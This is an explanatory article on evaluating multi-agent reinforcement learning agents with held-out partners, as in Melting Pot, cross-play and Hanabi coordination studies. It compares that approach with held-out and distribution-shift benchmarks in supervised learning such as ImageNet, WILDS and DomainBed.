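# Testing AI agents with unfamiliar partners, compared with held-out benchmarks in supervised learning

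## How a held-out benchmark works, and what changes when the test contains other agents

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the model) learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs labeled with the object they show. The goal is for the model to answer correctly on new examples. Researchers therefore set some examples aside, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the ones they set aside. This held-out test serves as a benchmark when many research groups run it and compare results.

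Since about 2020, researchers have tried to test agents in a similar way. An agent is a program that acts over a series of steps, for instance in a game, in traffic or in a negotiation, and its success often depends on what other agents or people do. In these tests, the held-out items are teammates, opponents or whole groups that the agent did not meet in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which introduced one such set of tests, compares its held-out agents to the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

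### The split, the score and the ranking

The ImageNet challenge was an annual competition that began in 2010. Its best-known task was to identify which of 1,000 categories of object a photograph showed. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers queried several image search engines for each category, in English and other languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object. The training images came from ImageNet. For validation and testing, the organisers collected more photographs in the same way and divided them at random. The 2012 edition had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. On the competition page, ImageNet (2012) said it would remove duplicates of the training photographs, which a program could have answered from memory.

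All the data should come from one procedure because the theory behind the test treats each example, picture and label together, as a draw from a single probability distribution. A random split then gives both parts of the data that same distribution. ImageNet only approximates this, since its validation and test images were divided at random but its training images came from an earlier collection. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook (Hardt and Recht, 2021), describes a worse case, a collection of handwritten digits in which US Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits. The researchers who turned it into MNIST, a very widely used benchmark, mixed the two groups' digits before splitting the data.

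Participants in the ImageNet challenge could choose their own training methods and use the validation images to compare versions of their program. They then ran the finished program on the test images, whose labels the organisers kept secret, and submitted its answers to a server for scoring. Outside the competition, researchers sometimes used the validation images for testing as well. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which describes a network from that year's challenge, uses the validation set as the test set in most of its experiments.

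Each photograph had one correct label. A program could give five answers, and it made an error if none of them matched the label. The organisers allowed five because a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and the picture alone did not show which of the two was the label. The score was the share of test images with an error. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels, so the labels were about 99.7% accurate.

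Entries were publicly ranked by score. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with an error of 16.42%, against 26.17% for the runner-up, and in 2014 Google won with 6.66%. The classification data were still the same five years after the Toronto win, according to ImageNet (2017), so researchers used a single split for years. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the resulting norm machine learning's "iron rule", under which a new method is justified largely by beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark. The order of the models may be more useful than their scores, because rankings of image models carry over surprisingly well from one collection of pictures to another, while accuracy figures do not, even between similar collections, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

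### What the test error estimates

Nobody cares about the 100,000 test photographs for their own sake. Lecture slides from ML Foundations (2021) make this point about ImageNet: a classifier should at least do similarly well on new data from the same source. Two quantities need separate names for this reason. The *true error* of a model is the probability that it gets a new example from the distribution wrong. The *test error* is the share of the *n* test examples that it gets wrong. Hardt and Recht use the more general terms risk and empirical risk, and for a model *f* they write:

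- true error: R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]
- test error: R_S(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

X is a random example, Y is its correct answer, E is the expected value, and S is the test set, with examples xᵢ and answers yᵢ. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Researchers never have the whole distribution, so they cannot compute the true error. The test error, which they can compute, is a good estimate of it under two conditions.

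One condition is that the test examples played no part in producing the model. Each test example is then a fresh draw from the distribution, and the chance that the finished model gets it wrong is exactly the true error. The test error is the average over *n* such draws, so its expected value is the true error. Error on the training examples can be much lower. A program that stored every training photograph with its label would make no errors on those photographs, but it could only guess on a new one, and five guesses among 1,000 equally common categories miss 99.5% of the time. The difference between performance on training items and on held-out items is called the generalisation gap, and for this program it is almost as large as possible.

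The other condition is that the test examples are independent of one another. This determines how far the test error is likely to stray from the true error by bad luck in the draw. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent quantities with a limited range, puts a ceiling on the probability of a miss of size ε or more:

P(|test error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

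Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). Slides from the Czech Technical University (2020) give the general formula for any confidence level. With 10,000 test images, the size of the usual MNIST test set, ε is 0.0136. A model that gets 5% of those images wrong therefore has a true error between about 3.6% and 6.4%, with 95% confidence. With ImageNet's 100,000 test images, the margin falls to about 0.4 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

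Hoeffding's inequality holds for any model and any distribution of examples, so its margin is wide. Russakovsky and colleagues instead used the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from the test images, with replacement, and recomputing each program's error on every sample. For the 2014 winner, this gave a 99.9% interval of 6.40% to 6.92%, or about 0.26 points either way. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.62 points for the same confidence and number of images. The bootstrap interval is narrower because it uses the observed spread of the errors, which is small for a program that is nearly always right.

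Both methods go wrong if the examples are less independent than they look. One example is what may be the first train-test split in machine learning, which Hardt and Recht trace to Woody Bledsoe. Around 1960, he worked with 1,800 handwritten characters, 36 from each of 50 people. He trained his program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other 10. If the 360 test characters were independent, Hoeffding's margin would be about 7 percentage points. But characters in one person's handwriting resemble each other. If only the writers count as independent draws, *n* is 10 and the margin grows to about 43 points. Splitting by writer still has an advantage over splitting the characters at random, because it tests the program on handwriting from new people. Anyone who tests an agent with unfamiliar partners must also choose what to count as one item.

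These margins apply to a single model that was finished before the test. They don't hold in this form once researchers test many models on the same test set and use the results to build the next model.

### Policies, returns and games

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier's answer about one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Describing a test for agents therefore requires some vocabulary from game theory. Leibo and colleagues define a game as having N players and being in some state at each step. Each player receives an observation, often only a partial view of that state, and chooses an action. The actions of all N players together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward each player receives. This definition covers traffic and negotiation as well as chess.

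A player's *policy* assigns a probability to each available action, given everything the player has observed and done so far. An *episode* is one play of the game from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward that a player or team collects in it. The expected return of player *i* depends on the policies of all the players, so we write it as Jᵢ(π₁, …, π_N), where πₖ is the policy of player *k*. An agent's expected return is therefore defined only for a particular set of other players.

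*Partner* here means any other agent or person in the test, including opponents. The players' interests may coincide, as in a team, or conflict, as in chess. In a *mixed-motive game*, they partly coincide and partly conflict, as among fishers who share a lake. Developers often train agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with agents being trained alongside it. DeepMind used self-play for its Go program AlphaGo. Self-play also offers an easy way to score an agent, but the score is measured with partners it trained with, much as training error is measured on photographs a classifier was trained on.

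### A new partner is a new task

Take a game with two players and let the partner's policy π₂ stay fixed. The agent chooses an action a₁ and the partner an action a₂. Since the agent has no control over π₂, the partner's choice is, from the agent's side, one more source of chance, like dice or weather. Averaging over that choice leaves a game with a single player. For a partner who looks only at the current state s, the probability of moving to a next state s′ is

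T′(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over the partner's possible actions and T is the transition rule of the original game. The rewards average out in the same way. If the partner also acts on what it remembers, its memory becomes part of the state. Leibo and colleagues use this step for any number of players: once the policies of the background players are fixed, a game for N becomes a smaller game for the agents under test.

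The partner is no longer a separate player, but π₂ is still part of T′, so a different π₂ gives a different T′ even if the board, rules and goal stay the same. In this sense, the partner is part of the agent's environment, and changing the partner changes the task. Leibo and colleagues note that, as a result, a policy that works well with one fixed set of co-players can become useless when the co-players change.

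In a simple example, two players each press a red or a blue button in each of ten rounds, and both earn a point whenever the colours match. An agent that always presses red earns 10 points with a partner who always presses red and none with a partner who always presses blue, although the red presser and the blue presser each earn 10 in self-play. A more flexible agent starts with red and then repeats whatever its partner pressed last. It earns 10 points with the red presser and 9 with the blue presser. Its policy is also fixed, because it always follows the same rule, even though the actions that rule produces can vary with the partner.

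An agent's average score in this game depends on its partners. If nine partners in ten press red, the agent that always presses red averages 9 points and the one that always presses blue averages 1. If nine in ten press blue, the two scores swap and the agent that always presses blue ranks first.

Using partners as test items therefore calls into question several assumptions that ImageNet's organisers could largely take for granted. There is no agreed population of partners to draw from, whereas the organisers collected photographs from search engines by a written procedure. They could also treat those photographs as roughly independent, but ten agents trained by the same method may be very similar. Each photograph had a correct answer, and without one for each partner, the agent's return is hard to interpret. In the button game, an average of 5 points is the best possible result with a partner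 who presses at random, but a poor result with one who always presses red. Finally, a photograph stays the same whatever the program answers, while a partner's next move can depend on what the agent has just done, and a partner who learns may come back with a different policy.

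## How Melting Pot applies held-out testing to social behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers long trained and tested their agents in the same environments, such as a fixed set of Atari games, so an agent could earn a high score by memorising the game. Around 2018, several groups began testing agents on game levels held out of training. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in July 2021, instead tests agents with other players that were held out of training.

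### Held-out levels for single agents

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed badly on the eleventh. To measure this, the researchers wrote CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. A program builds each level from one of about four billion numbers, called seeds. The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a fresh level in every episode, then tested all nine on new levels without further training. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had practised, and a difference was still noticeable at 16,000.

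The same program generated the training and test levels, so both came from the same distribution, as the theory behind held-out testing requires. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the method to a suite of 16 games called Procgen. They recommended training on 500 levels of each game and testing on the full range, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, agents played their training levels in a fixed order, roughly as they would in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

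Once a generator exists, making new levels takes almost no work. But they are all levels of the same game, and somebody has to design each new game by hand. The Procgen team wrote 16 generators. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers built four more games to evaluate the entries. Leibo and colleagues compare making a single test environment to designing and programming a new computer game, which takes far more labour than labelling a set of images.

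### Trained agents as test items

Melting Pot reduces the work of creating new tests by varying the players. Changing an agent's partners changes its task, and reinforcement learning can produce new policies for those partners with little human work. A designer can therefore build one game and train several groups of players with different habits, each of which makes the game a different test. The groups can serve as held-out items as long as the agents under test never practise with them.

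In DeepMind's announcement of *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), the researchers distinguish two things that can differ between development and use. For a self-driving car, the physical environment may change, such as the weather or the light, and so may the behaviour of other drivers. CoinRun and Procgen vary the physical environment, whereas Melting Pot keeps it the same and varies the other players. Researchers have studied the two kinds of variation separately. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), for example, leaves out multi-agent work.

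The method saves labour but still needs a lot of it. The first release had 21 hand-built games and about 85 tests, roughly four per game, and the designers had to decide what kind of social situation each test should create.

### From substrate to scenario

One of the games, Clean Up, has seven players, who earn a point for every apple they collect. The apples grow in an orchard and stop growing when a nearby river becomes too dirty. Any player can clean the river, but cleaning earns no points and takes the player away from the orchard. The group does best if some players clean, but each player would rather leave the cleaning to others.

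Leibo and colleagues call a game of this kind a *substrate*. It includes the map, the objects and the rules, but not the players. The agents under test are the *focal population*, and the held-out agents are the *background population*. A *scenario* is a substrate in which background agents occupy some of the player positions. For example, seven-player Clean Up with four background agents that mostly clean the river is one scenario, and Clean Up with three background agents that never clean is another.

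During training, researchers have unlimited access to the substrate and may use any method that doesn't involve the background population. They may, for example, let their agents see what the other players see, although this information is not available in the test. In the test, the agents' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, but the agents can still react to what they observe. The agents that Leibo and colleagues tested had a form of memory, so an agent could in principle notice during an episode that nobody else was cleaning and start to clean.

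The score for a scenario is the *focal per-capita return*, the average return of the agents under test. In a slightly simplified notation, the formula is

R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) · Σ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ(π₁, …, π_N | M)]

where the sum runs over all N player positions and

- M is the substrate
- f is the focal population, and g the background population, each of them a probability distribution over policies
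- c is a list of N ones and zeros, in which cᵢ is 1 if a focal agent occupies position i and 0 if a background agent does
- m is the number of focal positions, that is, the number of ones in c
- πᵢ is the policy of the player in position i, drawn at random from f if cᵢ is 1 and from g if cᵢ is 0
- Rᵢ is the expected return of that player when these N policies play together
- E is the average over the random draws of policies.

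If three focal agents in Clean Up earn 90, 120 and 150 points, the score for that episode is their average, 120, whatever the four background agents earn. Since the background agents' points do not count, a focal agent can raise its score in ways that lower theirs. In one scenario, a single focal agent joins seven players who nearly always cooperate, and Leibo and colleagues state that a rational visitor's objective is to exploit them. For this reason, they also suggest measuring how much the background agents earn, to indicate roughly how the focal agents might affect people.

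Melting Pot fills each focal position with an independent random draw from the population, so its developers cannot ensure that particular agents appear together. Suppose that, of seven agents trained on Clean Up, two have learned to do all the cleaning and five only collect apples. A scenario with four focal positions would contain no cleaner in (5/7)⁴, or about 26%, of its episodes. Leibo and colleagues chose this rule to penalise populations that rely on a fixed division of labour.

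### Resident, visitor and universalisation modes

Leibo and colleagues mix the two populations in different proportions. They explain why with the example of a self-driving car manufacturer, which does not know in advance whether its cars will be rare on the road or make up most of the traffic.

In *resident mode*, the focal agents are in the majority. These scenarios mostly test whether the agents still cooperate as they learned to in training when a few of their partners are unfamiliar. In one Clean Up scenario, four focal agents play with three background agents that collect apples and never clean.

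In *visitor mode*, the background agents are the resident majority, and the visitors often need to recognise and follow a local convention. In one substrate, eight players collect objects in three colours, and when two players meet, they earn points only to the extent that their colours match. No colour is better than another, so a visitor does best by collecting the same colour as the seven residents. In other scenarios, visitors need to do the opposite of what the residents are doing. Some background agents in Clean Up alternate between 250 steps of cleaning and 250 steps of eating, and the visitors do best if they eat while the residents clean and clean while the residents eat. In some other scenarios, the two populations are equally large.

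*Universalisation mode* has no background agents. The test draws one policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every position, to find out what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Developers could run the same test during training, and if they do, Leibo and colleagues do not regard it as a test of generalisation. They included it because it helps to diagnose failures. In one game, players keep two cycles of chemical reactions going. Agents trained with a method called OPRE averaged 237.9 points with the agents they had trained with, between 138 and 178 in the four scenarios with background agents, and 1.5 when every player was a copy of the same agent. The agents had specialised in different parts of the work, so copies of a single agent could not do all of it.

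### How designers make the background agents

The designer first describes the behaviour that the scenario needs, such as "always plays rock" in a version of rock, paper, scissors, and then looks for a reward that produces it. The software registers events in the game, such as one player eating an apple or stunning another player, and the designer can reward any of them. Training a background agent is therefore easier than training a focal agent, which has only the image on its screen and the game's own points to learn from. If no single reward produces the right behaviour, the designer trains the agent in several simple behaviours and writes a short script that switches between them. Leibo and colleagues used this method to make an agent that cleans the river only while others are cleaning.

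Background agents also have to play with unfamiliar partners, because later users of the benchmark will bring their own focal agents. The designers therefore train them alongside some agents that play for the game's ordinary points and are likely to resemble future focal agents. They then run each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed agents, some familiar and some not, and reject it if it does not show the intended behaviour, for example if a "rock" player collects paper. This check cannot establish how the agent will behave with future focal populations.

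The method can even produce partners with skills that no one knows how to train directly. In one game, pairs of players have to guard the two entrances of a room full of apples, and each has to trust the other to guard one entrance and not to pick the trees bare. Existing methods rarely taught agents to do this. The designers drew an invisible line down the middle of each room and penalised the background agents for crossing it. Each agent learned to stay on its own side, so it guarded one entrance and harvested only its half of the room. To a focal agent, these agents look like trustworthy partners, although they learned to avoid the line rather than to trust anyone.

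### The 2021 experiment

Leibo and colleagues tested three training methods: A3C, which is well established; V-MPO, which was newer and held the best results on many single-agent benchmarks; and OPRE, which was designed for games with several players. For each method and substrate, they trained one agent per player position, all together, for one billion steps each. They also used each method to train what they called *prosocial* agents, which pooled their rewards so that each worked for the group's average instead of its own points. To average results across games with different point systems, they rescaled the returns in each scenario to between 0 and 1.

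V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. The three were similar in mixed-motive games, and V-MPO's lead came from competitive games such as King of the Hill, in which two teams of four fight over an area in the middle of the map. Against a held-out team in that game, V-MPO averaged −3.2 points, while A3C averaged −969.5, barely better than the −990.4 of agents that acted at random. Self-play could not have revealed this difference, because one team's gain is the other's loss, so every method averages zero against itself. The researchers trained each method only once per substrate, so the experiment does not show how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

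Results in self-play and the scenarios differed most clearly for agents that shared rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. A player who counts only its own points is therefore always better off defecting. If the players pool their points, the average is 3 when both cooperate, 2 when one does and 1 when neither does, so cooperating always raises the average by a point. Melting Pot's version has eight players who meet in pairs, but the outcomes rank in the same order. Sharing rewards thus removes the dilemma from training, so every agent learns to cooperate and gets little practice with partners who defect.

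Leibo and colleagues published the OPRE agents' raw returns in three substrates. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt stag earn 4 points each. A player who hunts hare earns 2 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts stag while the other hunts hare earns nothing.

| Substrate and co-players | OPRE, own reward | OPRE, shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, self-play | 7.1 | 22.8 |
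| Prisoner's dilemma, six focal agents and two defectors | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one focal agent and seven cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| Stag hunt, self-play | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag hunt, one focal agent and seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Stag hunt, one focal agent and seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Clean Up, self-play | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Clean Up, four focal agents and three who never clean | 0.0 | 18.7 |

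In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors were enough to lower the reward-sharing agents' score from 22.8 points to 6.6. The ordinary agents, which had apparently learned to defect in training, scored about the same as before. Leibo and colleagues say reward-sharing agents score poorly in such cases because they learned only cooperative strategies, which defectors could exploit.

This explanation is plausible for the scenarios with defectors and hare hunters, but it doesn't explain every result in the table. Reward-sharing agents also did badly with seven partners who always cooperate, where nobody was exploiting them. Part of the reason may be a problem that Leibo and colleagues mention elsewhere. When players pool their rewards, an agent receives points for what others do, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions helped. Some agents can become "lazy" and leave the work to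 the rest. A lazy agent may do little harm to a group's average in self-play, but as a lone visitor it is scored only on the points it earns itself.

Reward sharing did help in Clean Up, where selfish agents trained with any of the three ordinary methods earned nothing in self-play. The reward-sharing versions earned between 36.9 and 188.6 points, and they kept an advantage when three of the seven players refused to clean.

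Whether reward-sharing agents do better than ordinary ones can depend on how many uncooperative partners they have. In a 16-player game called Commons Harvest: Open, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch that the players strip completely is lost. Ordinary agents picked the patches bare and earned about 16 points in self-play, about half of what random players earned. The reward-sharing agents earned between 51 and 66. They still did slightly better than the ordinary agents when the group included two greedy background agents, but all three reward-sharing versions did worse when it included six. A claim about how well reward sharing generalises would therefore need to specify the partners.

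### Melting Pot 2.0

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. They also added roles, so that players in the same game can have different abilities and views of it. In the new baseline experiment, they trained each method three times per substrate.

The ranking changed in 2022, when A3C, renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE, which had been second in 2021. The researchers mainly attribute the change to PopArt, a component that keeps learning stable when rewards differ greatly in size. Only V-MPO had it in 2021, but all three methods had it in 2022. The researchers also mention the new scenarios and changes to the computing setup as possible reasons for OPRE's fall, and they warn against treating the results as a definitive comparison because they did not tune the methods carefully.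 The 2021 ranking may therefore have reflected an implementation detail more than the merits of the three learning methods.

Agents that shared rewards again scored lower overall. They did best in a few games, among them Clean Up, Commons Harvest: Open and, this time, versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In three groups of substrates, including a cooking game and a capture-the-flag game, no method scored much above random play. Agapiou and colleagues concluded that the suite was far from solved.

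Researchers have continued to use Melting Pot. A public contest used the suite in 2023, and *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) tests a new training method with held-out background populations on five Melting Pot tasks. Other studies use only the games. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), for example, takes three games from version 2.4.0 and holds out two of twelve "personas", or styles of behaviour, that a game character can adopt.

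### How far the ImageNet comparison holds

Leibo and colleagues compare their background agents to ImageNet's test images because researchers use both for evaluation but not for training. This part of the comparison describes the rules accurately, but the two benchmarks enforce them differently. ImageNet's test labels were secret, whereas DeepMind released Melting Pot openly, so researchers could train agents on the test scenarios, as Leibo and colleagues did with some reference agents. Agapiou and colleagues accept any training method as long as researchers "do not cheat" by training on the test scenarios.

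ImageNet and Melting Pot are less alike in their training data. Participants could tell from ImageNet's training photographs what the test would be like, because Russakovsky and colleagues collected the test photographs with some of the same procedures. Melting Pot provides the substrate but no sample of the background population, g. During training, the agents' partners come from their own population, f, but in the test many come from g, which a designer has shaped for the purpose. The equivalent for ImageNet would be to announce the 1,000 categories and leave participants to take their own training photographs.

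Melting Pot tests agents under *distribution shift*, meaning that the test items come from a different process than the training items. Kirk and colleagues make the same distinction among single-agent benchmarks. In their terms, CoinRun tests agents on new items from the training distribution, and Melting Pot would belong with the benchmarks that test on a different distribution. The shift is only partial, because the map and the rules stay the same.

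The shift also changes how to interpret the gap between training and test scores. In CoinRun, this gap measures how far an agent has specialised in its training levels. Kirk and colleagues point out that when the two distributions differ, the test may be easier or harder than the training, so even a gap of zero does not prove that an agent generalises perfectly. In an extreme example from Clean Up, the ordinary OPRE agents earned nothing in self-play, but three of them averaged 330.6 points each when they joined four background agents that kept the river clean. Their scores rose because there were now apples to eat, not because they had become better players.

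A test that draws training and test partners from the same distribution would be of little use to the car manufacturer, who cannot obtain a representative sample of the cars that competitors will build in five years. Some distribution shift is part of the problem that Melting Pot is meant to represent. But its designers acknowledge that, for agents to succeed, self-play should have explored behaviour similar to that of the background population. Whether it has done so depends on both the training method and the background agents the designers chose to make.

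## How different the test partners are from the training partners

Melting Pot does not measure how different its background agents are from an agent's training partners. Other researchers have tested agents at several distances from training. Roughly from nearest to farthest, the new partner can be:

- an agent from another run of the same training method
- an agent from another method that also aims at cooperation with strangers
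- an agent from an ordinary method, whose developers did not have strangers in mind
- a program that follows hand-written rules
- a person.

This order reflects how much the partner's origin has in common with the agent's. It is not always the order of difficulty.

### Cross-play

Reinforcement learning involves random choices, such as the agent's initial weights and the actions it tries. A number called the seed determines these choices, so researchers can get an independent run by training again with a different seed. *Cross-play* means testing agents from different runs together.

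Suppose half of a method's runs in the button game produce two agents that always press red, and the other half produce two that always press blue. Every pair earns 10 points in self-play. Agents from two different runs press the same colour half the time, so they average 5 points. Red and blue are *conventions* here. They are equally good ways to coordinate, but each works only if both players use it.

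Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the general formula for two players who share a return J. In slightly simplified notation, the cross-play score of a training method A is

XP(A) = E[ ½ · ( J(π₁ᵃ, π₂ᵇ) + J(π₁ᵇ, π₂ᵃ) ) ]

where a and b are independent runs of A, π₁ᵃ is the policy that run a produced for player 1, and E is the average over runs. The formula has two terms because the two positions may involve different work, so each run supplies player 1 once and player 2 once. For *inter-algorithm cross-play*, the formula stays the same but run b comes from a different method, B.

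Cross-play within one method is the closest counterpart to a random split, because the agent and its new partner come from the same process. Even this small change can greatly lower a team's score. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents for a game in which four players start in the middle of a grid and must reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 990.0 points with their training partners and 77.4 with agents from other runs. Agents trained by the researchers' own method, which uses partners that have learned to avoid certain states of the game, averaged 982.0 and 957.2.

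All ImageNet entrants classified the same photographs, but in cross-play each method supplies its own test partners. A method can therefore score well by making all its runs alike. If every run of method A learns to press red and every run of method B learns to press blue, both methods get a perfect cross-play score of 10, but their inter-algorithm score is 0.

### Partners from other methods

Something similar happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. A perfect game scores 25 points. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested six training methods in the two-player version. They measured cross-play within each method, then paired the same agents with 40 agents from four ordinary self-play methods.

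| Training method | Other runs of the same method | 40 ordinary self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT (the researchers' own) | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-Belief Learning had the best score in the left-hand column and the worst in the right-hand one. Hui and colleagues conclude that it lacks genuine zero-shot coordination ability. Whether that is fair depends on how the term is defined. Strictly, *zero-shot coordination* means designing a training method whose independent runs can cooperate, and Off-Belief Learning's runs did so almost perfectly. It failed at cooperating with unknown teammates whatever their origin, which is usually called *ad hoc teamwork*. A developer who controls every agent in a system might care only about the left-hand column.

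The self-play agents did better with the 40 outsiders than with other runs of their own method, so partners with a more distant origin were, on average, easier to work with. The 40 agents are a sample of possible strangers, and Hui and colleagues acknowledge that these agents may bias the results. But only the right-hand column allows a direct comparison between methods, because there every method meets the same 40 partners.

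### Rules and people

Designers can test an agent with a partner that follows hand-written rules, so none of the partner's behaviour comes from training. They know what it will do and can vary one habit at a time. But a poor score may mean only that the rules produce behaviour unlike anything the agent will meet in use.

Testing with people is the most direct way to evaluate an agent meant to work with them, but it is expensive. Many researchers therefore use a *human proxy*, a program trained to imitate recorded human play. Kang and colleagues tested agents with both people and proxies in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes in a small kitchen. Forty participants each played 35 one-minute episodes, one for every combination of seven training methods and five kitchens. They did not know which method had produced their partner, and the researchers varied the order.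 Scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents. The researchers' own method, which led in cross-play and with partners from other methods, also came first in all five kitchens with both proxies and people.

In this study, the method that led in the tests without people also led with people. This is limited evidence that cross-play predicts coordination with people, because it concerns one winning method in one game, and participants had only a minute with each partner. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) write in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict coordination with people. Simmons and colleagues plan to test this with 100 participants.

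### Distribution shift in supervised learning

Researchers in supervised learning faced a similar question about what a score on one kind of test predicts about performance on another. They could not answer it with a random split, so they built benchmarks whose test data come from a different source than the training data.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets of this kind in *WILDS*. One contains images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, in which the model must detect tumours. The model is trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from another. With standard training, accuracy was about 93% on new images from the training hospitals and about 70% on images from the test hospital. Another dataset contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, some of which are held out.

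DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, applies the same idea to seven image datasets. In one, the same seven categories of object appear as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and researchers hold out each style in turn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, did about as well as any of the many special methods proposed for such problems. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless its developers specify how to choose its settings without data from the test domain. This requirement also applies to tests with new partners. Kang and colleagues, for example, chose two settings of their method separately for each kitchen, using the values that worked best in their experiments.

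In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of many image models before and after a shift in the data. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, and after they rescaled the axes, the points often lay close to a straight line. Accuracy usually fell after the shift, but models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data. Where this holds, an ordinary held-out test is enough to choose between models. They reported exceptions, including the tissue images from WILDS, for which the relationship was much weaker.

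Later work found cases where the relationship reverses. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they examined a biased selection of models. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features that let a model memorise them, can be enough to make the relationship negative. The line therefore holds only for some datasets and models, and researchers have to check for it in each new setting.

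Nobody has established a comparable regularity for agents with new partners. The Hanabi results do not suggest one, because Off-Belief Learning falls from first place to last, although the other five methods have the same order in both columns. With so few methods, one exception this large makes cross-play an unsafe basis for choosing an agent to work with outsiders.

### What counts as a kind of partner

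Hospitals are a convenient way to split a dataset of tissue images. The record of where each image came from predates any model, so researchers can hold out a whole hospital without first deciding what makes it different. The hospital label only roughly indicates the differences that matter, such as how the laboratory stained the tissue, but it is easy to check and everyone can use the same label.

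Partners have no such label. Researchers can group them by origin, such as the seed or the training method, but partners from two runs of the same method may follow incompatible conventions, and partners trained by different methods may behave the same way. Researchers can instead put two partners in the same situations and count how often they act differently. But partners who act differently may still need the same help, such as two cooks who walk around a counter in opposite directions.

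A third possibility is to compare what the partners require from a teammate. Ni and colleagues do this when they sort their training partners into groups. For two pairs of agents, A and B, each trained together, they define similarity as

s(A, B) = ( J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ) / ( J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂) )

Similarity is what the agents earn after swapping teammates divided by what they earn with their own. In the button game, two pairs that press red have a similarity of 1, however they were trained, and a red pair and a blue pair have a similarity of 0. This measure comes closest to what matters for coordination, but it depends on the game and requires a trained teammate for every partner. Unlike the name of a hospital, it can't be written down in advance.

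*Molten Pot* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using Melting Pot's scenarios as ready-made labels. It is a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recordings and cannot practise. It has about a terabyte of recorded play from 47 scenarios in five substrates, and three evaluation settings:

- In setting 1, the agent learns and plays in a single scenario, with the same background population throughout.
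- In setting 2, it learns from the pooled recordings of all of a substrate's scenarios and must handle their different partners without being told which it faces.
- In setting 3, the training and test scenarios are different, and the researchers chose the splits to isolate particular social changes.

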